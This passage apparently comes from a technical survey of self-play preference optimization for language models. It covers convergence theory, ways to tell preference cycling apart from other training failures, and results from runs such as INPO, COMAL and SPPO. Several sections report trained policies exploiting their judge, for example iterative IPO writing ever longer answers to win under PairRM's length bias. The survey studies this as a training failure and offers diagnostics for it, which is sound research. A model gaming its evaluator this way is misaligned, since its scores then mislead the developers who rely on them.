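At equilibrium, the row player picks the bottom row with probability of only about δ, and the column player picks left slightly less than half the time. Starting from even mixtures, the learning process goes through three stages:

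1. Right earns more than left at first, so the column player moves towards it. That makes top the cheaper row, and the row player moves almost entirely to top.
2. Against top, left is better than right, but only by δ. The column player therefore takes on the order of 1/(ηδ) rounds to return to an even mixture. All this time top keeps outperforming bottom, and its accumulated lead grows to the order of 1/(ηδ).
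3. The column player passes the equilibrium, and bottom becomes the cheaper row. The row player should now shift a little towards it, but first the accumulated lead has to run down, which takes on the order of 1/(ηδ) more rounds. The column player meanwhile moves well past equilibrium, and the duality gap is a constant that doesn't depend on δ.

A small enough δ can delay convergence by any amount. In simulations with η = 0.1, the length of the slow stage was inversely proportional to δ.

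The two players in this game have different options, so it isn't a preference game. Pairing each row with each column turns it into one with four responses. To compare two responses, we play each one's row against the other's column, and the margin is half the difference between their payoffs. If the policy starts from the even mixture, its choices of row and column stay independent, and each follows the original process with half the step size. The duality gap is also the same. So the slow convergence can occur with a judge's preferences too.

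The two theorems are compatible. Chen, Zhou and colleagues show that for a fixed game, the policy eventually converges at a linear rate, while Cai, Kroer and colleagues show that for any fixed number of rounds, there is a game that hasn't converged by then. The four-response game has a full-support minimax policy, so the convergence theorem applies to it, but its rarest response has a probability of about δ/2. A delay on the order of 1/δ is well within a burn-in bound that grows like 1/p⁶. A developer who doesn't know the minimax policy can't tell in advance how long the burn-in will last.

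Cai, Kroer and colleagues attribute the delay to a lack of forgetting. Multiplicative weights sums all past win rates equally, and the forecast changes only the most recent terms. They prove the same result for several other ways of turning the totals into probabilities, and conjecture that shrinking the step size over time wouldn't help.

Optimistic gradient descent-ascent adjusts the probabilities directly and resets negative ones to zero. A response at zero builds up no deficit, so it can return as soon as it starts winning. The last policy's gap shrinks like 1/√T in every game, with constants that depend only on the game's size. But the resetting step requires a list of all the probabilities, which a language model doesn't have.

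A fixed reference also reduces the influence of old win rates. In EGPO, each round multiplies that influence by 1 − ητ, so a lead that a response gained many rounds ago fades. This is why EGPO can have a guarantee that depends only on K and the target accuracy. The developer has to choose that accuracy in advance because it determines τ, and further training doesn't improve the policy much beyond it.

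### Turning an average into a last policy

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem with a simple reduction. Each player runs any algorithm whose average policy converges, but in each round plays the running average of that algorithm's policies. The last policy played is therefore the average, which converges.

The difficulty is that the underlying algorithm needs win rates against its own latest policy π_t, while the players only meet the average π̄_t. Since a win rate is linear in the opponent, the missing value can be recovered by subtraction:

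P(y ≻ π_t) = t × P(y ≻ π̄_t) − (t − 1) × P(y ≻ π̄_{t−1})

The underlying algorithm therefore receives the same inputs as it would on its own and produces the same policies. Applied to optimistic multiplicative weights, the reduction gives a last policy whose duality gap is at most on the order of (ln K)/T in every game. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the policy in use is no longer the one that multiplicative weights produces.

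The guarantee holds at every round, so the number of rounds T doesn't have to be chosen in advance. Cai, Luo and colleagues point out that a guarantee for only a preset final round is much easier to get, since an algorithm could run normally for T − 1 rounds and then output the average.

The reduction redefines the last policy, but for a language model it doesn't make that policy easier to store. The policy in round 100 is a mixture of 100 networks, so the developer still has to keep them all or distill them into one. The subtraction also magnifies errors. If the two measured win rates in round 100 are each off by one percentage point, in opposite directions, the recovered win rate is off by 199 points.

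To control these errors with sampled outcomes, Cai, Luo and colleagues keep the policy fixed in stage t for a number of samples proportional to t⁴. After t stages, the total number of samples is of order t⁵ and the gap is of order 1/t, so the gap shrinks only as the inverse fifth root of that total. A hundred stages take about two billion samples, times K and a logarithmic factor.

### When each round is one comparison

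Almost all the rates so far are for algorithms that know every response's win rate exactly in each round. *The Harder Path* (2025) studies how fast the last policy can converge when each player instead samples one response per round, sees only whether it won, and doesn't learn what the other player chose. The best possible rates are slower for the last policy than for the average policy. The next table lists them, leaving out constants and the dependence on the number of responses.

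| What each player sees | Policy | Error after t comparisons | Comparisons for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own result only | Average | t^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Own result only | Last, in expectation | t^(−1/3) | 1 million |
| Own result only | Last, with high probability | t^(−1/4) | 100 million |
| Own result and opponent's response | Last, with high probability | t^(−1/2) | 10,000 |

*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that reaches the t^(−1/4) rate, up to logarithmic factors.

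The last policy converges more slowly because it has to test rare responses and perform well at the same time. The only way to find out whether a rare response has become good is to use it, which makes the current policy worse if the response is still bad. Occasional bad rounds may have little effect on an average, but a guarantee for the last policy has to hold in every round.

Preference data is more informative than this, because whoever collects the comparisons knows both responses. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that knowing both is enough to restore the t^(−1/2) rate.

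Knowing both responses doesn't make the problem easy. Suppose x always beats y and ties with z, and y beats z by a tiny unknown margin. Then z is slightly exploitable, but only comparisons of y with z can reveal this. A policy that often uses y loses badly to x, but an algorithm that drops y early never detects that z is exploitable. Setting aside a share γ of each player's choices for random exploration doesn't achieve the best rate either. It adds about γ to the gap, while a given pair of rare responses comes up in only γ²/K² of the rounds, so its estimated margin has an error of about K/(γ√t). The two terms balance when both are about √K × t^(−1/4).

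The algorithm of Hait and colleagues works in stages, each twice as long as the last. It estimates the full preference matrix from the previous stage's comparisons, then solves the estimated game with a log barrier, a bonus proportional to the sum of the log probabilities of all responses. The barrier keeps every probability above zero and lets a response become rare only if its estimated performance is clearly worse than the policy's. Rare responses have the least accurate estimates, but the gap in performance leaves room for error. The proof also requires the policy to change slowly, and it shows that no probability grows by more than a factor of 16K from one stage to the next.

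The gap shrinks like K²/√t, up to logarithmic factors. In two simulated security games with 21 to 61 options per player, the algorithm beat five alternatives over ten million rounds.

Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, improves the bound to √(K/t), which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm builds on the average-to-last reduction. It collects comparisons with a weighted average of auxiliary policies and the previous phase's policy, which serves as a safe baseline. The auxiliary policies learn by multiplicative weights from reweighted outcomes, since the responses were sampled from the average rather than from the auxiliary policies themselves. If an auxiliary policy favors responses that the average rarely uses, the reweighted outcomes are very noisy, so the algorithm learns less from that round and gives that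 policy less weight in the average. The algorithm needs only a few lists with one number per response, not a matrix.

The settings in the proof are so cautious that, with three responses and 90% confidence, the guaranteed gap takes more than seven million comparisons to halve for the first time. Theoretical constants are often larger than necessary, so much less cautious settings could work in practice.

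None of these algorithms yet trains a language model. They store or update a separate number for every response, and they start by sampling all responses equally. A better algorithm of the same kind would still need many comparisons, because √(K/t) is also a lower bound. Without any assumption about how responses are related, the number of comparisons must grow at least in proportion to the number of responses.

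Developers also don't always need a guarantee for every intermediate policy. If they collect all their data before release, they can generate responses with an exploratory policy and release a different one. The slower rates matter most when the policy used to collect comparisons also answers users.

Assuming that preferences follow from features of the responses can reduce the dependence on K. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes each response by d numbers and models the preference between two responses using a d-by-d matrix. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the result, so the model can represent cycles. The algorithm only has to learn the matrix, however many responses there are.

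The results are for the regularized game, where the penalty makes small errors in the matrix less harmful. The policy's gap is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error, so halving the error cuts the bound on the gap to a quarter. The strongest bound on the total gap over all rounds grows only like (log T)², but it is also proportional to d⁴, which is 100 million for 100 features. It also requires the available responses to cover all directions in feature space. Because it limits only the total, the policy in any particular round, including the last, could still be poor.

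## What has been observed when language models are trained this way

No published run appears to show a language model going around a preference cycle. Several runs show later checkpoints doing worse than earlier ones, but other training failures can look the same on a graph. A model can overfit the training prompts, write ever longer answers because the judge favors length, or exploit some other weakness of the judge. Few papers report the comparisons needed to tell these apart.

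### What a cycle would look like in the checkpoints

The direct test for cycling is to save the policy from every round and compare every pair using the training judge. If training cycles, a late checkpoint would beat its predecessor but lose to a much earlier one. Iterative IPO shows this pattern in the example game when run at step size 10. Each entry is the win rate of the row's policy over the column's.

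| | Round 2 (mostly c) | Round 4 (mostly a) |
|---|---|---|
| Round 4 (mostly a) | 76% | |
| Round 8 (mostly b) | 18% | 88% |

Every policy in this run also beats the one just before it.

When the policy rotates slowly near the minimax policy of a three-response game, a newer policy's margin over an older one is proportional to the sine of the angle between them. The newer policy wins if they are less than half a turn apart and loses if they are between half a turn and a full turn apart, so no reversal can appear before half a turn, which takes 15 rounds at step size 1. In the example game with very small steps and the usual start, the newer policy wins about 56% of the time after a quarter turn and 44% after three quarters.

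Cross-play can also detect cycling even though each prompt has its own game. At any moment, the policies for different prompts are at different points on their orbits. The win rate against an outside opponent depends on those positions, so averaging it over prompts can hide the motion. Because the win rate between two checkpoints depends on how far the policy has turned between them, its average still shows the motion unless the prompts rotate at very different speeds.

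Other causes leave different traces:

| Cause | What cross-play would show |
|---|---|
| Rotation | The new checkpoint beats its predecessor but loses to an older one, even on training prompts |
| Overfitting to prompts | It loses to older checkpoints on new prompts but not on training prompts |
| Exploiting the judge | It keeps beating older checkpoints under the training judge but loses under an independent one |
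| General deterioration | It loses to its immediate predecessor under the training judge |

When answers grow longer during training, the policy is usually exploiting the judge. Repeating the comparisons with answers of similar length would show how much a win depends on length.

A run of 42 rounds has 43 checkpoints, counting the starting model, which form 903 pairs. Comparing every pair on 805 prompts takes about 727,000 judgments. Using every sixth checkpoint cuts this to about 22,500. Ordinary improvement during real training can hide a reversal, so it helps to fit a score to each checkpoint and look at the comparison results that the scores don't explain.

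### Forty-two rounds with a small model

In the longest published run, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, for up to 42 iterations. They split the UltraFeedback dataset's prompts into six subsets of about 10,000 and used one per iteration, so 42 iterations made seven passes over the prompts. The latest policy wrote five answers to each prompt. A judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly, selected the best and worst for training. The same judge then compared the trained models' answers to instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test set.

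Iterative IPO improved fastest at first, but it fell behind the other methods after one pass, while its answers rapidly grew longer. INPO declined after five passes, but COMAL kept improving until the sixth. The next table gives the win rate of each row's model against each column's, using the last checkpoints. INPO appears twice, once with a penalty weight (1/η) of 0.01 and once with 0.002.

| | Starting model | DPO | IPO | Iterative IPO | INPO, 0.01 | INPO, 0.002 | COMAL |
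|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO | 67.3% | 62.4% | 58.8% | – | 50.9% | 49.1% | 45.5% |
| INPO, 0.01 | 70.4% | 63.0% | 61.6% | 49.1% | – | 48.1% | 41.6% |
| INPO, 0.002 | 68.6% | 61.1% | 59.9% | 50.9% | 51.9% | – | 43.2% |
| COMAL | 74.5% | 67.8% | 65.1% | 54.5% | 58.4% | 56.8% | – |

INPO's best checkpoints had done better, beating the starting model 77.0% of the time with the larger penalty weight and 73.7% with the smaller one. Iterative IPO lagged in this run but showed no such decline. Its best and last checkpoints have identical win rates over the starting model, DPO and IPO, presumably because they are the same checkpoint.

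COMAL's best checkpoint beat all the others, but its 51.3% win rate over INPO's best is a statistical tie, since the margin of error with 805 prompts is about 3.5 points. COMAL's lead among the last checkpoints is real but has more than one possible cause, because after two passes, when INPO's progress had stalled, Liu and colleagues both moved COMAL's reference and raised the penalty weight from 0.002 to 0.01.

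The four iteratively trained models in the table can be ranked without a cycle. But they come from different runs, and testing for rotation would require head-to-head results between checkpoints from the same run, which are missing. Liu and colleagues played each checkpoint against a panel of the best checkpoints and plotted only the average. INPO's average fell, which could have happened because the policy rotated or because its answers got worse.

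INPO lost 5 to 7 points against each of the starting model, DPO and IPO. The similar losses weakly suggest deterioration rather than rotation, which would usually help against some opponents and hurt against others. But all three opponents are early models and could lie on the same side of an orbit. Liu and colleagues suspect convergence, overfitting or both.

INPO's fixed reference doesn't rule out rotation either. With a penalty weight of 0.002 and ητ = 1/3, exact updates would spiral outward in any three-way cycle with ω above 0.0015, and ω is 0.21 in the example game. Three epochs of training per iteration presumably fall far short of an exact update, so the actual step size is unknown.

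Each prompt also came up only seven times in the forty-two iterations, and in between, the policy for that prompt changed only through what the network learned from other prompts. A cycle that depends on the particular prompt had seven chances to move, while a cycle in general style, such as brief answers losing to detailed ones and detailed ones to structured ones, could have moved in every iteration.

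### Larger models and a judge that cannot cycle

The later experiments of Liu and colleagues use Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B for 18 iterations, or three passes over the prompts. To imitate annotators with different tastes, they averaged two Bradley–Terry reward models:

P(y ≻ y′) = ½ σ(Δ₁) + ½ σ(Δ₂)

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the amounts by which y outscores y′ under each model. In general, no single Bradley–Terry model can reproduce this judge, but the judge's preferences are still transitive. Response y wins more than half the time when σ(Δ₁) exceeds 1 − σ(Δ₂) = σ(−Δ₂), which happens exactly when Δ₁ + Δ₂ is positive. The sum of a response's two scores therefore determines its rank, so the preferences cannot form a cycle.

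Leaving ties aside, each prompt then has a response that beats all others. Training with small, exact steps converges to that response, and iterated best response can only move up the ranking. Mixed policies can still beat one another in a cycle, as in the example with the numbers 1 to 9, but nothing keeps training in such a cycle. An intransitive judge therefore did not cause any problems seen in these runs.

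With iterative IPO and INPO at a penalty weight of 0.002, Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved for six iterations and then deteriorated rapidly in the seventh, the first to reuse prompts. Qwen2.5-7B didn't deteriorate on the same schedule, so reuse alone can't explain the decline. Liu and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-8B-Instruct was harder to improve further because Meta had already post-trained it extensively.

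Raising the weight to 0.1 kept Llama-3 stable but held INPO close to its starting point. After 18 iterations, the INPO model lost 83% of its comparisons to a model trained with one pass of ordinary IPO. The theory allows a loss this large because a weight of 0.1 with ητ = 1/3 makes τ about 0.033. At that τ, an opponent can have a win rate 33 points above 50% against the regularized equilibrium if its KL divergence from the reference is at least 10.

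COMAL used a weight of 0.002 for the first six iterations and 0.1 for the rest. Its final checkpoint beat the best checkpoint of iterative IPO 60.2% of the time and that of INPO 64.2% of the time. The experiment lacks a natural control, which is iterative IPO with the same change of weight after six iterations. The Qwen2.5-7B comparison is cleaner because all three methods kept the weight at 0.002. COMAL won 56.9% of the time against iterative IPO and 57.9% against INPO in that comparison, so moving the reference every six iterations seems to help for some reason other than escaping a cycle.

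Much of that advantage may be specific to the training judge. When GPT-4 judged the Qwen2.5 models against fixed opponents, iterative IPO scored 42.9% on AlpacaEval and COMAL 42.2%. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the scores were 64.5% and 63.0%. These gaps are too small to rank the methods, but COMAL's lead does not appear on either benchmark.

The win rates from these runs also do not fit a single Bradley–Terry score per model, even though the judge was transitive. Llama-3 trained with iterative IPO beat the original model 94.2% of the time. COMAL beat the iterative IPO model, but it beat the original only 90.4% of the time, compared with the roughly 96% that Bradley–Terry scores would predict. The difference is well outside sampling error. A poor fit is therefore not enough to diagnose a cycle, which requires a checkpoint to lose to one that it should beat.

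### How often judges produce cycles

Language models used as judges sometimes contradict themselves. *TrustJudge* (Yidong Wang et al., 2025) reports violations of transitivity in about 15% of cases with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge. This measure counts contradictory ties as well as cycles, such as rating a equal to b and b equal to c but preferring a to c. Using the judge's full probabilities instead of its single most likely verdict reduced the figure to about 4%, so much of the inconsistency came from keeping only the most likely verdict. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yi Xu et al., 2025) reports that intransitive judgments made the ranking of models depend on which baseline they were all compared with.

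Comparable figures for people are scarce. Preference datasets rarely include all three pairs among three answers, and even more rarely include enough judgments per pair to estimate a probability. Cycles appeared in 1.6% of the matrices in the HelpSteer simulation, but that share depends on the simulation's rule for choosing an attribute for each pair.

Noise alone can produce many apparent cycles. If three answers are equally good and the judge compares each pair once, the three verdicts have eight equally likely combinations. Two of these are cycles, so a quarter of such triples look cyclic. More comparisons per pair don't help when the answers are equally good, because the majority verdict is still equally likely to favor either one.

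When the answers do differ in quality, repeating each comparison greatly reduces false cycles. Suppose three answers follow a Bradley–Terry model in which the best beats the middle one 60% of the time, the middle beats the worst 60% of the time, and the best beats the worst 69% of the time. One comparison per pair produces a cycle 22% of the time, while a majority vote over 25 comparisons per pair lowers this to about 4%. A judge that favors whichever answer comes first can also create false cycles, so each pair needs judgments in both orders.

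The number of cycles is also a poor predictor of how training will behave. If each response in a three-way cycle beats the next only 55% of the time, training takes about 218 rounds at step size 1 to go around the cycle once. Even a strong cycle is harmless if some other response beats every response in it. A useful measurement would take answers that a trained policy gives, estimate the margins between them, and check whether any available response beats them all. None of the studies here reports this.

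### Runs of three or four rounds

Most of the papers that introduced these methods report only about three rounds of training. The table lists their main results. For every method except MPO, the last column gives the win rate over GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 before and after training, corrected for answer length.

| Method | Starting model | Training judge | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
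| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | PairRM, 0.4 billion parameters | 3 | 17.1% to 28.5% |
| SPPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM | 3 | 22.9% to 38.8% |
| INPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on examples | 8-billion-parameter preference model | 3 | 16.0% to 42.6% |
| MPO | Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on examples | 2-billion-parameter preference model | 3 | Beats the starting model in 79.5% of safety comparisons, loses 9.6% |

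Corby Rosset and colleagues (2024) reported a similar gain on AlpacaEval 2.0 for *Direct Nash Optimization*, from 7% to 33% with a 7-billion-parameter model. The practical version of their method is close to iterative DPO. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the training preferences and also judges AlpacaEval 2.0, so the result measures success with the same judge whose preferences the model was trained on.

These runs were very unlikely to show rotation. Three rounds at step size 1 cover only about a tenth of a full rotation in the example game. SPPO, INPO and MPO also used different prompts in each round, so they never repeated a prompt against an updated opponent. Steady improvement over GPT-4 Turbo or the starting model is expected early in almost any training path.

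The SPPO experiments do include a small version of the cross-play test. Its developers trained Mistral with SPPO, iterative DPO and iterative IPO for three rounds each and compared the resulting models pairwise under PairRM, the training judge. With every method, newer models beat older ones. A different judge gave a different picture:

| Round | Iterative DPO | Iterative IPO | SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
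| 1 | 23.8% (1,723) | 23.8% (1,693) | 24.8% (1,855) |
| 2 | 24.2% (2,028) | 21.1% (2,660) | 26.9% (2,019) |
| 3 | 22.3% (2,189) | 20.1% (2,760) | 28.5% (2,163) |

The percentages are length-corrected win rates over GPT-4 Turbo, and the numbers in parentheses are average answer lengths in characters. Iterative IPO kept winning under PairRM, the training judge, while its length-corrected score fell and its answers grew by more than 60%. In the third round, it beat SPPO under PairRM. "Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment" attributes this to PairRM's bias towards long answers. The pattern is one of judge exploitation rather than cycling, because the newer models never lost to older ones under PairRM.

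Iterative DPO also lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, from 41.9% before training to 32.3% after three rounds. These problems have correct answers, so intransitive preferences in the evaluation can't explain the drop. With SPPO, the score hardly changed, rising to 42.7%.

The INPO paper tested the effect of the method's fixed reference by setting τ to zero, which reduces INPO to iterative IPO. The length-corrected AlpacaEval score fell from 42.6% to 41.6%, and the Arena-Hard score from 37.8% to 36.5%. These drops are within sampling error for benchmarks of 805 and 500 prompts, although the paper calls the margin clear. The losses were similar, at 2.2 and 1.1 points, when a Bradley–Terry reward model was the judge. That judge can't produce a cycle, so any benefit of the reference over three rounds probably comes from something other than preventing cycles,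 such as limiting how much the policy exploits the judge.

### Changing the opponent

Nash-MD's summarization experiment is the most systematic comparison of opponents. Each model trained for 10,000 steps at τ = 0.008 against a mixture of its latest policy and a fixed reference, with the reference's weight ranging from 0 (pure self-play) to 1 (always playing the starting model). PaLM 2 Large, a much larger model than the training judge, compared the final models, with a margin of error of up to 2.3 points.

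| Weight of the reference | Win rate over self-play | Win rate over reward-trained model | Win rate over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.2% | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 50.4% | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 54.5% | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 49.9% | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 45.1% | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 31.0% | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 | 21.1% | 14.8% | 94.3% |

Training only against the starting model gives the worst results, even when the trained model is evaluated against the starting model. "Nash Learning from Human Feedback" suggests that this policy may have overfitted to the judge's reaction to one particular opponent. It is less certain that giving the starting model a small weight in the opponent mixture works better than pure self-play. As that weight rises from 0.125 to 0.375, the win rate falls from 59% to 50% and then rises to 55%. These changes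 are larger than evaluation error and suggest that results vary a good deal between training runs.

All the methods in the experiment used the same settings, such as the learning rate. The researchers who ran it note that this may explain why their results differ from those reported for online IPO and IPO-MD, which uses the Nash-MD mixture with the IPO loss. The researchers who tested those methods tuned each one separately.

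The gain at 0.125 probably doesn't come from reduced cycling, because moving the opponent slightly towards the reference hardly changes the rotation. A more plausible explanation is the stronger regularization that comes with a constant weight.

The full table compares 14 models and contains cycles. In one, the averaged Nash-EMA network with the longer memory beats the reward-trained model 51.0% of the time, the reward-trained model beats self-play 51.1%, and self-play beats the averaged network 51.2%. All the cycles fall within a group of five models whose contests are closer than 52 to 48. Two of the ten triples in that group are cyclic, whereas coin flips would produce 2.5 on average. Under this judge, the table therefore shows no sign of intransitivity beyond noise.

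A simpler comparison tested MPO on safety prompts. Three rounds of self-play lowered the average harm score on one test set from 6.4 to −11.4, while training on the same number of prompts without self-play lowered it only to −4.2. Judged by GPT-4o, the self-play model beat the starting model in 80% of comparisons, while the model trained without self-play did so in 30%. MPO normally uses one network as both opponent and reference, so updating the reference may have contributed as much to the gain as updating the opponent.

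A more recent test compares Nash Prox, online IPO and online DPO with the same choice of opponent, since all three sample both answers from the latest policy. Gemma-3-4B was trained with each loss using a 2-billion-parameter judge, and the results were evaluated by a separate model, Gemma-3-27B. Nash Prox beat online IPO 56% of the time and online DPO 53% of the time. The gain over online IPO is reasonable evidence that the second anchor helps with real networks.

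This experiment is weaker evidence about cycling. Online DPO diverged in the synthetic games, but here it came closer to Nash Prox than online IPO did, so the synthetic ranking did not carry over. The experiment leaves out Nash-MD and EGPO because each configuration would have taken about 1,000 GPU-hours with the available code. Nash-MD is slow because it samples from the geometric mixture, and EGPO is slow because it repeatedly moves optimizer data in and out of memory.

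### In large training pipelines

Developers of large models use parts of self-play preference optimization, usually mixed with other kinds of training. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with new preference data from the latest models and a DPO stage. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* report (2025) describes a method closer to the one the theory assumes. The latest model writes several answers to a prompt, and a critic based on the same model ranks them through pairwise comparisons, so an answer's reward depends on how it compares with other answers from the latest policy.

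Much of Kimi K2's training is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where correctness doesn't depend on the opponent, so cycling is a concern mainly for open-ended tasks such as writing. Neither report includes a table comparing checkpoints head-to-head.

Moonshot also keeps training the critic, so a late checkpoint could lose to an early one only because the critic's standards had changed. To rule this out, all the comparisons would have to use one frozen copy of the critic. But those comparisons would not show a cycle caused by changes in the critic. Finding one would take a second set of comparisons with a critic from another stage of training.
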